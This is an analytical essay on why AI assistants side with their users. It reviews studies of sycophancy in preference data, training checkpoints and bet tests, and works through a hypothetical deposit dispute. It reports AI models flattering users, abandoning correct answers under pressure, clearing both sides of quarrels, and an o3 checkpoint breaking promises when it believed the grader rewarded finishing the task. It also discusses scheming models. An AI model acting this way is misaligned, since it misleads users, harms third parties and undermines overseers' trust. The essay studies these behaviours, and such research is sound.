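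### Who is asked, and how

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *ELEPHANT* paper, reports that preference datasets also reward social sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, reports that the published *ELEPHANT* paper found higher rates of social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, but that the differences were small.

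Bhattacharjee and colleagues then examined three datasets themselves. Agreement is not a fault when the user is right, so they had an AI grader assess both whether the user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The grader rated agreement on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

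| Dataset and raters | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers choosing as if the request were theirs | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public site voting between two models' answers | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

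HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used. The Meta team calls the overall signal weak, and ties are the most common result in every dataset. The signal is clearer when ties are excluded. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

Even a preference of 59 to 41 could have a large effect. Under the formula for the ideal policy, training multiplies the odds of an answer by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. The raters' odds here are about 1.43 to 1, so at β = 0.1 the factor is about 35. This assumes that agreeableness is the only difference between the answers, that the odds are the same in every comparison, and that training reaches the ideal solution. None of these assumptions is true in practice, so we can't tell from the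 data alone whether training on them will change a model a lot or hardly at all.

The margins vary greatly with the kind of claim the user makes.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ana's claim that Ben owes her money would probably belong in the second row, or in the third if she is clearly wrong. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly in the third row, where siding with the user does an outsider the most harm. In Community Alignment, the preference disappeared or slightly reversed. The researchers included any category with more than 100 comparisons, and in a category near that minimum a margin of −2.3 could easily be chance, though the contrast with +23.4 is much harder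 to explain that way.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' role explains part of the contrast. Someone voting in Chatbot Arena may choose the answer they like, while an annotator in a project about values may think harder about whether the answer is right. They did not test this explanation, and the datasets also differ in their users, topics and candidate answers. They found that raters favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to be challenged, as Ana is likely to be while she is angry with Ben.

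Rewarding agreement with valid claims can also cause trouble because, as the Meta team points out, a model trained on many such examples may learn that agreement in general earns reward. The researchers did not train any models on the preference data, so they did not test whether this habit would carry over to invalid claims.

### Rubrics that sound kind

The researchers trained models with AI judges. They started from a catalogue of values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and chose 20 because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. A Claude model then wrote a scoring rubric for each value, from instructions that never mentioned sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

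For each value, the team trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. Training raised the probability of answers that the judge scored above the average for the same request. After 1,000 steps, the team measured how often each copy agreed with claims it should have challenged.

The copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with the user 39.88 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.93 per cent for the copies trained on the opposite values. This gap of 2.95 points had grown steadily, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500. In all 20 pairs, the copy trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often. So a reward can increase siding with the user even when nobody intends it, and the effect grows with further training.

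The effect was small, though. A copy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89 per cent of the time. Emphasising a value raised that rate by only about 2 percentage points, and the opposite rubric lowered it by about 1, so most of the inappropriate agreement was there whichever rubric the judge used. When the researchers chose 20 values at random instead, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists in one small model, under conditions chosen to bring it out.

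### Testing every checkpoint

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the prediction. A different team ran the grid simulations. The paper studies three model families whose developers have published a checkpoint after each main training stage: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). All three went through pretraining, SFT and then preference training by DPO or a related method.

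The researchers gave each checkpoint three tests. In the first, a model answers questions in mathematics and medicine, and the user then insists on a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of these challenges that make the model abandon a correct answer. In the second, a user describes their background and opinions and asks the model to take a position on a related question. The score is the share of clear answers that side with the user, so 50 per cent is neutral. The third test, from *ELEPHANT*, averages several measures of social sycophancy, including how often the model comforts people who ask for advice and how often it accepts the assumptions in what they write.

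| Test | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
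| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the model's score before preference training was at least 92 per cent of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of about 0.3 points. The simple prediction fails in these models because the tendency to side with the user was already strong before preference training and didn't consistently grow during it.

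The three tests gave rather different results, however. Models abandoned correct answers most often straight after pretraining, and all three families did so less often after SFT. But SmolLM3's developers gave it an extra round of training on reasoning before SFT. After that round, it abandoned correct answers only 24.5 per cent of the time, and SFT then more than doubled the rate.

The evidence that SFT increases sycophancy is clearest for social sycophancy, where SFT raised the score by 27 to 35 points in every model family. The scores after pretraining are less reliable than the rest because models at that stage often ramble or repeat themselves, and the researchers counted only the coherent and relevant answers, which were fewer than half.

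The opinion test is the least favourable to their conclusion. Even after pretraining alone, the models sided with the user about 72 per cent of the time, but this may not have been agreement. In one item, a researcher called Mark introduces himself and explains his views, and the text then asks whether "you" agree with a related claim. A program that has only learned to continue text might go on writing as Mark.

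Dividing the SFT score by a later score also understates the later stages' effect, because a neutral model would already score 50. In points above 50, Tülu 3 had 83 per cent of its preference-trained score after SFT, while OLMo 3 had only 68 per cent of its final score. OLMo 3's agreement rose by 21.9 points between pretraining and the final model. SFT added 8.0 of these points, preference training 2.2, and the last stage of reinforcement learning 11.7.

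Yang and colleagues describe that last stage as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually means automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics. They don't say what it rewarded in OLMo 3, so the cause of the increase is unclear. If only checkable answers earned a reward, agreement with users' opinions grew as a side effect of learning something else. If the stage also included an AI judge's ratings of ordinary conversations, the increase could simply reflect a reward that favours the user. Agreement on political questions rose the most, from 75 to 93 per cent. In Tülu 3, the stage with the same name added only 1.5 points.

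### Both sides of a quarrel, stage by stage

The researchers also ran *ELEPHANT*'s perspective-swap test, which is closer to Ben's situation. The table shows how often each model found both people in the same quarrel not at fault. The last column shows how often the final model found posters not at fault when Reddit had blamed them.

| Model | Both sides cleared after SFT | After preference training | Final model | Condemned posters cleared by the final model |
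|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% | 65.6% |
| OLMo 3 | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| Tülu 3 | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The table leaves out the scores after pretraining, when each model gave almost the same verdict whatever the story. SmolLM3 condemned nearly everyone, and OLMo 3 cleared nearly everyone.

Again, preference training had no consistent effect. It raised the score by 6.5 points in OLMo 3 and by 1.9 in Tülu 3, and lowered it by 24 in SmolLM3. Part of SmolLM3's fall may come from answers without a usable verdict, which count as not clearing anyone and rose from 11 to 17 per cent on the condemned posts. SmolLM3's score later rose to 60.5 per cent when its developers made the final model by averaging the preference-trained one with another checkpoint, a step that involved no further reward.

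The scores for Tülu 3 are almost no evidence of partiality, because a model that clears more than 99 per cent of condemned posters will clear both sides of almost any quarrel. OLMo 3's score is also about what one would expect from a model that lenient. The comparison of "I" with "Person A" would separate leniency from partiality, but Yang and colleagues did not run it on their checkpoints. Their results show when these models became lenient and comforting, but not whether or when they began to favour the user as such.

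OLMo 3's free answers to the condemned posters show why a single score can mislead. Preference training made the model more likely to comfort the poster (from 74 to 88 per cent) and to avoid direct guidance (from 66 to 84 per cent), but less likely to accept the poster's framing of the situation (from 88 to 70 per cent). Human commenters accepted the framing in 65 per cent of cases. Ben might well prefer the later model, which is kinder to Ana but more likely to question her story. OLMo 3's overall social score rose by 4 points at this stage, but it leaves out both the fall in accepted framing and the rise in indirect answers on these posts.

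### Looking for the source in the examples

To find out why the tendency appears when it does, the researchers examined the training data. They began by comparing a model's internal activity when its answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed. The average difference over 450 pairs is a pattern of activity associated with agreement, called a direction. Adding this pattern to the model's activity while it writes should make it more sycophantic. At the highest strength, this raised the sycophancy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3.

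The researchers then ran samples of the training data through each final model and measured how strongly each sample activated the pattern. SFT examples and preference data had similar average scores in two of the model families, while preference data scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3. But training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that SFT gives models more exposure to sycophancy.

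This evidence is weaker than the checkpoint scores. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the datasets with the highest scores consist of arithmetic problems about invented people. In one problem, a farmer called Mr Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report. It's hard to see how such problems would teach a model to flatter anyone. The researchers observe that high-scoring examples tend to include cheerful words and named people, so the scores may reflect style as much as sycophancy.

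Comparing averages is also misleading, because preference training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The relevant comparison is therefore between preferred and rejected answers, and the preferred ones scored higher in all three families. By this measure, the preference data did push towards agreement, as Sharma and colleagues had found in other data. But preference training lowered SmolLM3's scores on two of the three tests and left the third unchanged, so raters' preferences in a dataset aren't enough to predict how a model will behave after training on it.

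### Reward at one remove

Preference training could still be a cause of the strong scores after SFT. Much of the SFT data in these three families comes from more advanced models that had already been through preference training. If raters' preferences taught those models to please their users, models trained on their outputs could learn the same habit by imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because the developers of the more advanced models don't publish the details of their training.

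The human answers in *ELEPHANT* give the objection some support. People answering requests for advice comforted the person asking 19 per cent of the time, while the three models did so between 65 and 84 per cent of the time after SFT. The models therefore weren't imitating ordinary people giving advice online. They might have been imitating older assistants or the developers' own idea of a polite assistant. A contractor writing examples by hand, as for InstructGPT, could easily have chosen a reassuring tone without the involvement of a reward model.

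The researchers ran one preliminary check on 1,000 pairs of replies that people had written to Reddit posts. The replies that other readers preferred scored slightly higher on the agreement pattern, but in only about 52 per cent of pairs. Both the preferred and the rejected replies scored far below the SFT data. The researchers note that the low scores may only reflect differences in style between human and machine writing. Low scores would also be expected if assistants had learned the pattern from other assistants. A more informative test would run SFT twice on the same requests, once with answers written by people and once with answers from a preference-trained model, and compare the results.

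Until someone does this, the objection is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't rescue the original prediction. If defenders of the reward explanation can attribute any early sycophancy to some older model's reward, results from a single model's checkpoints can hardly refute their theory.

These results do fit a more modest version of the explanation, in which reward training tends to preserve habits that the reward doesn't oppose. If SFT produces a model that comforts Ana and accepts her account of the deposit, a reward based on how well the answer suits her would do little to change that behavior. The reward would then explain why the habit persists, even if it didn't create it. Sharma and colleagues gave the same interpretation of the sycophancy that remained after Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

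The checkpoint results all come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, tested in English and scored largely by other models. The large commercial assistants may have developed differently. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that a change in the reward could make an already trained model noticeably more sycophantic within a single release. But the proprietary models in *ELEPHANT* told both sides of a quarrel that they weren't at fault much less often than the open-weight ones did, so something in their training may have limited the tendency. It could have been better SFT examples, a better reward or both, but outsiders can't tell without the companies' checkpoints.

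## Does favouring the user require a learned loyalty?

According to the structural explanation, an assistant can come to favour its user without any aim of serving her. The argument runs as follows:

1. The reward depends only on what the episode contains.
2. People outside the conversation can therefore affect the reward only through whoever judges the answer.
3. Reward training makes high-scoring answers more common.
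4. So a model can become partial to its user without having any aim of serving her.

### Testing the premises

A conversation-scoped reward, by definition, depends only on the episode. One round of training on ratings fits this definition well, but a developer's work over several years fits it less well, because the developer hears from the public after each release and can change the next reward.

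The claim about judges follows, but it is weaker than it sounds. Although Ben has no direct influence on the score, he may have considerable indirect influence if the judge cares about him even a little. Both claims would also be true of an assistant with perfectly fair judges.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that, among the answers the model already gives, those that favour the user tend to score higher. Without it, strengthening high-scoring answers wouldn't consistently shift the model for or against the user. This premise is empirical, and the evidence for it is mixed. In two of the three preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, raters leaned towards the more agreeable answer, but in the third they hardly did. This evidence is also indirect, because agreeing with Ana isn't quite the same as favouring her over Ben.

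Reward training makes high-scoring answers more common, but partiality may begin earlier. In the small open models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the tendency to please users was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The argument can allow for this, because a model can also copy slanted letters without having an aim. But the partiality would then have started with the choice of examples, and the reward would explain only why it lasted.

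The conclusion is only that a system can favour the user without a learned loyalty, so one trivial program is enough to prove it. Suppose a program stores only the probabilities of the three letters to Ben, and training adjusts them according to the formula for the ideal policy. After training, the program writes the one-sided letter 65 per cent of the time, even though it contains no information about Ana, let alone an aim of serving her.

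However, that program can handle only one request. A real assistant writes letters about quarrels that weren't in its rated examples, so training must have given it something that carries over to new cases. We can't tell from the structural argument what that is.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

The model may have learned to pursue the reward itself. The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued against assuming this, in an essay claiming that reward is not the optimization target. A reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computation produced the answer that scored well. If the model wrote Ana's letter by imitating lawyers' letters, her thumbs-up strengthens that imitation but doesn't automatically create an interest in thumbs-ups.

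The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes a disagreement over whether agents make reward their target. Its author understands Turner to say that this would happen only under conditions too narrow to cover future, more powerful systems. The writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post's author asks for proofs or experiments that would show when each view is right.

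Part of the disagreement comes from using "goal" to mean both what training optimises and what the trained agent pursues. Another post, *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, separates these meanings. The two can differ in a model that has finished training, because it still acts but no longer learns from the results. Ana's rating can be the measure of success in training even if the finished model pursues something else, or nothing at all.

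Turner's point is a good reason not to infer a model's aims from its reward, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise 87 per cent of the time after training on documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task. The rate was 9 per cent when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty.

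That result comes from a coding task and a checkpoint without safety training. The researchers suggest that a model may reason about graders in such tasks but rely on "user-satisfaction heuristics in ordinary chat". The experiment therefore shows that reward training can produce a model that tracks its grader, but it doesn't show that Ana's assistant tracks one.

This definition also helps in thinking about loyalty, because it identifies an aim by what the behaviour depends on, so nobody has to decide whether the model feels anything. A model has an aim of pleasing Ana if its answers change with its information about what she would like. It is loyal to her if they change with its information about what is good for her, even when she would neither notice nor approve. If the model has only a habit, its answers depend on familiar cues in the text, such as an angry tone or a request for a letter.

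### Four things the model might have learned

The model may have picked up many small conversational habits that together favour the user, though none of them is about the user. For instance, it might accept the first account it receives, open with reassurance and leave out of a letter whatever weakens the user's case.

The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes a related possibility it calls a "kludge", which is a model that pursues a set of stand-ins for whatever training selected, such as saying sycophantic things to the user. A kludge is a little more than a set of reflexes because it does pursue things, but no single goal connects them.

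The model may instead aim to win the approval of whoever the user is, adjusting its answers to what that person seems likely to approve of. It would side with Ana in her chat and with Ben in his.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) makes a similar distinction between habit and approval-seeking. It proposes several modes of sycophancy, each combining traits from a standard framework of human personality. In the "passive affiliative" mode, the model is gentle, flexible and dependent on reassurance but not very prudent, so it puts keeping the peace ahead of checking the facts. In "strategic ingratiation", it is flexible and lively but less sincere, and it agrees when agreement is socially rewarded. The paper presents these modes as testable hypotheses, not claims about a model's psychology.

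It also matters whose approval the model would seek. If training uses Ana's clicks, Ana is both the user and the grader. If an AI judge scores the answers, a model might learn to give answers that score well, and these would please Ana only where her preferences match the judge's scoring.

Pretraining text describes many professionals who act for others, such as solicitors, agents and doctors. A good solicitor presses her client's claim and leaves the other side to find its own adviser, but she won't lie for the client. She can do this without being especially fond of him. A model that had learned to play such a role would favour the user within limits.

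*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general account of how this could happen. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training the model on an answer to a request makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

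The evidence for this account includes emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests went on to express a desire to harm people. On this account, someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways too. The broader malice didn't appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because a decent programmer might write such code if asked.

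In the deposit case, this suggests that the wording of Ana's request affects what the model learns from her thumbs-up. If she asks for the strongest possible letter, a one-sided letter is consistent with almost any obliging character. If she asks for a fair letter and the model still leaves out Ben's repair, the letter is consistent with a character who cheats on her behalf or is careless. The same score could therefore teach compliance in the first case and something closer to loyalty in the second. Nobody seems to have tested this with letters like Ana's.

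Marks and colleagues also cite research that found the model's internal activity for the Assistant to be close to its activity for helpful professionals. The relevant pattern existed before any assistant training. This makes the professional role a serious candidate, although a developer may have added traits that no solicitor has. Outsiders can't easily check, because developers publish little about how they shape an assistant's character. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026) describes such character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

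A loyal model would aim to serve the user's interests regardless of her approval or the norms of its job. It could be loyal to a particular user, such as Ana, or to whoever the user is. Loyalty to Ana would require the model to recognise her across conversations, which it can't do without memory or identifying details. Loyalty to users in general requires only that the model can tell which participant is the user, and the chat format marks that clearly.

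A real model could combine these dispositions, and it might also have learned something else. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* includes "schemers", which would please users and graders to gain influence for some unrelated long-term goal. Marks and colleagues describe another possibility, in which a model trained to keep users engaged develops a simple mechanism for switching between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though no character it plays has that goal. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

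### Where the predictions differ

In ordinary training, all of these dispositions could produce the same letter. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that several motives may produce identical behaviour in training but very different behaviour later. Højmark and colleagues likewise argue that a model tracking the grader is usually indistinguishable from one tracking what its developers intend until the grader's preferences conflict with the developers'.

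The table lists three situations that could distinguish between the candidates. In the first, Ana would love a letter accusing Ben of theft, but it would ruin her chance of recovering the deposit. In the second, Ben is now the user and Ana is absent, but the assistant has a record of helping her with the same dispute. In the third, the model has good reason to believe that nobody is scoring its answer.

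| What the model has learned | Ana would love a letter that harms her own case | Ben is the user and Ana is absent | No score is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational habits | Usually writes the letter, since her wording invites it | Sides with Ben | No change on familiar requests, erratic on strange ones |
| Aim of winning approval | Writes the letter | Sides with Ben | No change if it seeks Ana's approval, but possibly a large change if it seeks a grader's |
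| Role of a helpful professional | Warns her and lets her decide | Keeps Ana's confidences, and helps Ben within limits or declines | No change while the role fits the situation |
| Loyalty to Ana | Warns her and may try to talk her out of it | Protects Ana, even at Ben's expense | No change, and finds new ways to help her on strange requests |
| Loyalty to whoever is the user | Warns her and may try to talk her out of it | Advances Ben's interests | No change, and finds new ways to help on strange requests |

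The theft letter separates approval-seeking from loyalty. Much of what the withdrawn GPT-4o update did was bad for the users themselves, which suggests habits or approval-seeking rather than loyalty. This evidence isn't decisive, because loyalty can be foolish. A doting parent may give a child whatever she asks for and believe it is good for her.

The same letter is weak evidence of loyalty, since a good solicitor would also warn Ana. A better test would be a chance to tell a lie that would win Ana the money and that Ben could never detect. Someone acting only from the professional role would refuse, while someone loyal to Ana would at least be tempted. But a decent friend would also refuse, so only a willingness to lie would be strong evidence of loyalty.

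Putting Ben in the user's place distinguishes loyalty to Ana from most of the alternatives, but not loyalty to users in general from habit or approval-seeking, since all three lead the assistant to help Ben. The perspective-swap tests in *ELEPHANT* can't show whether a model is capable of personal loyalty, because the models had no record of having helped the other person and so had nobody to be loyal to.

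Learned loyalty by definition persists without reward, but habits and roles do too. Once training ends, the network no longer changes, so whatever it learned continues to operate in millions of conversations that nobody rates. An assistant that still favours Ana when no reward is available could therefore be loyal, or it could just be following a habit or playing a role. The difference should appear when her request is so unusual that familiar phrases don't help and the model has to work out for itself what would be good for her.

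Trained dispositions can also affect text that training did not score. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a request to help poison a water supply. The model wrote the outcome that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time, and the other outcome 1 per cent. Across many versions of the experiment, the model before assistant training typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The result shows that a general disposition persisted outside the assistant's own replies, but it concerns which task the model would face, not whose side it takes.

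Only one candidate in the table, an aim directed at a grader, predicts a marked change when the score disappears. Højmark and colleagues say that the approval such a model was tracking is undefined when no grader is present. They add that a model that satisfies graders only as a means to another end has no reason to continue once graders can't affect that end. But a model that aims for Ana's approval can still pursue it without a score, because she is in the chat. Testing this requires changing what the model believes about scoring, because switching the scoring off without its knowledge wouldn't change its behaviour.

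### Why training selected a behaviour and what produces it now

The strongest objection to the structural explanation is that it covers only why training selected behaviour that favours the user, not what produces that behaviour in the finished model.

The same two questions arise for parental care. Animals that looked after their young left more surviving descendants, so caring for offspring became common in many species. This explanation is compatible with human parents loving their children, and love may well be how natural selection produced this care. Similarly, if a loyal model would write letters that Ana rates highly, a reward that omits Ben could select for loyalty. The structural explanation would then be true even though the model was loyal.

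The claim that the structure of the reward *alone* explains partiality can mean two things. It can mean that the scores were enough to select a partial assistant, so nobody at the company had to want one or train loyalty on purpose. It can also mean that the finished model has no inner disposition to serve the user. The first claim doesn't imply the second. Both are true of the program that stores three probabilities, but we know the second only because we can see everything the program contains.

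*two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* finds the comparison with evolution unhelpful for explaining the difference between what training optimises and what an agent pursues, because people are born with very few goals and learn most of them from feedback during their lives. But the same difference can arise with learning. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may end up sharing to get praise, out of habit, or because she cares about the other child. The praise would explain how she came to share in all three cases, so we couldn't use it to work out which one was true.

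Animal care also doesn't always require attachment. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, apparently in response to the chick's gaping mouth and calls. Natural selection for feeding young produced a response to cues that a cuckoo can exploit. Because the same kind of selection can produce very different mechanisms, the objection shows only that loyalty is possible, not that it is probable.

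The mechanism matters most when circumstances change. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* illustrates this with people. Selection favoured each of their motives somewhere in the past, but people with different motives live different lives today. Some people want children, for example, and plan towards having them. The post adds that much of human motivation comes from culture, and that its model of selection leaves out what happens when an agent reflects on its own motives. If assistants gain longer memories and more contact with each other, their motives could change during use, and the original reward would explain less of what they do.

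Someone who defends the structural explanation can accept all of this, because the explanation involves no claim about the model's inner aims. It conflicts with learned loyalty only if the defender also claims that the assistant's behaviour is nothing more than a response to scores, and the three premises don't support that claim.

### Is loyalty an unnecessary assumption?

A defender who wants the stronger conclusion can appeal to simplicity. On this view, if habits shaped by the reward would produce every slanted letter we have seen, loyalty explains nothing further, and we should leave it out until someone shows a behaviour that those habits can't explain.

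There is some historical support for this caution. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master natural language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to other agents too readily and relied too much on anecdote. The paper is about hidden, hostile plans, but it is easy to make the same mistake about an assistant that tells Ana "I'm on your side". Pretraining text is full of such sentences, so a model can produce one without any corresponding disposition.

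Some direct evidence also points to separate habits. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) examined three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly without pressure. For each behaviour, they found a direction in the model's internal activity, much as Yang and colleagues did for agreement.

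In an early part of the network, the directions for true and false agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with a similarity below 0.2 throughout. Adding one behaviour's direction to the activity of Qwen3-30B changed that behaviour strongly and hardly changed the others. The researchers found a similar pattern in two smaller models.

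If a single drive to please the user directly produced both praise and false agreement, strengthening one should have strengthened the other. The results therefore fit separate habits better than a single mechanism. But Vennemeyer and colleagues claim only to have ruled out a fully unified account, and they allow that the behaviours may share some structure that their method can't detect. A common aim could also produce the two behaviours through separate mechanisms. A loyal friend may praise you one day and agree with you the next, and someone could prompt her to do either without affecting her loyalty. The experiment also involved no third party like Ben, so it couldn't show whether the model was weighing one person's interests against another's.

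*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats open praise and subtler forms of social sycophancy, such as validation, as measures of the same tendency to flatter and affirm users, differing mainly in how explicit they are. It also acknowledges the evidence that praise and agreement are separable inside a model. Both can be true, since behaviours grouped by their effect on users can still have different causes in the network.

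The main reply to the simplicity argument is that an explanation with fewer mental terms may be simpler for us, but training doesn't select for that. It tends to find whatever solution the network can learn easily, and one general disposition may be easier to learn than a hundred separate habits.

An invented calculation shows when this would be so. Suppose each kind of request needs its own habit, and each habit costs 10 units of change to the network. A general disposition costs 100 units once, plus 2 for each kind of request to which the model must learn to apply it. For n kinds of request, the general disposition is cheaper when

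100 + 2n < 10n

so habits are cheaper for up to 12 kinds of request, and the general disposition is cheaper from 13. If pretraining has already supplied most of the disposition, so that its fixed cost is only 20 units, it becomes cheaper from 3. Since assistants deal with far more than 13 kinds of request, the saving could be large, though nobody knows the real costs.

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that a general behaviour can be more efficient for a model to learn than a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task in their training data, but that learning to misbehave generally is measurably more stable and efficient. Experts surveyed beforehand had not predicted that narrow training would have such broad effects. Marks and colleagues similarly argue that reusing a character from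 pretraining is a simple way to fit later training, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to several purposes.

These results weaken the simplicity argument, but they favour general dispositions, not loyalty in particular. A reader commenting on the forum post *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy* says that a change of personality is easier to learn than a conditional rule, because it applies everywhere and the model doesn't have to work out which inputs call for it. If so, loyalty might even be at a disadvantage, though the reader concedes that the distinction isn't sharp, since some personalities are conditional.

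A loyal model must identify the user and treat her differently from other people, while a model that is lenient with everyone doesn't need to tell them apart. The chat format makes the user easy to identify when she is the one typing, so loyalty may add little complexity. Still, if simplicity were the only consideration, general leniency would be a better guess than loyalty. It would also explain why the newest models that Isley and colleagues tested were about as lenient with "Person A" as with the user.

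The professional role has a different advantage as an explanation, since pretraining includes many examples of people who work for a client but refuse to do certain things. That role could explain both why an assistant writes Ana a firm letter and why it refuses to forge a receipt for her. Loyalty could explain the refusal only if the assistant also has scruples.

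## Which observations can tell the explanations apart?

Habit, approval-seeking, a professional role and loyalty could all produce the same slanted letter to Ben, and the perspective-swap result of 48 per cent doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers can learn more by changing one feature of the situation at a time, such as whether somebody visibly loses or whether the claim is the user's own.

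### A bet that somebody must lose

If Ana has bet Ben £20 on a fact, a wrong verdict in her favour costs him £20. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) used bets of this kind to test four models released in 2024 and 2025. Its 100 questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and each had one correct and one incorrect answer. The user says that she and a friend have bet on the question, gives both answers and asks who wins. The model may reply only "You" or "Friend".

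The user was right in half the prompts, and her answer appeared first in half. Each model judged every prompt 50 times. The table shows how often each model declared the user the winner.

| The user's answer | Should win | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, given first | 100% | 81.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| Right, given last | 100% | 83.9% | 89.0% | 85.2% | 99.0% |
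| Wrong, given first | 0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| Wrong, given last | 0% | 4.8% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| All prompts | 50% | 43.1% | 45.3% | 53.0% | 56.1% |

(The paper's abstract names Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its methods section names Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

An unbiased model can make mistakes, but they should hurt the user and the friend equally often. Gemini's mistakes favoured the user. It awarded her 18 per cent of the bets she should have lost and denied her 6 per cent of those she should have won. Claude's mistakes favoured the friend, with rates of 3 and 17 per cent. Mistral's also favoured the friend, while GPT-4o's slightly favoured the user.

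All four models also favoured whichever answer came last. If Ben Natan and Tsur had always put the user's answer first, Gemini would have looked almost neutral, with the user winning 50.8 per cent of the bets. If they had always put it last, the user would have won 61.5 per cent. Testing only one order can therefore make a preference for the last answer look like a preference for the user, or hide a real preference for the user.

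A model loyal to the user should decide doubtful cases in her favour, or judge them fairly if it also has scruples. Scruples could stop it from awarding her a bet she had lost, but they can't explain why Claude and Mistral so often told her she had lost when she had won. These results therefore count against simple loyalty in both models.

A reward could produce this overcorrection if its judges treated wrongly favouring the user as the worse mistake. Suppose the model thinks the user is right with probability p, and the judges deduct c₁ points for a false "You" and c₂ points for a false "Friend". Then "You" has the better expected score only if

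p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

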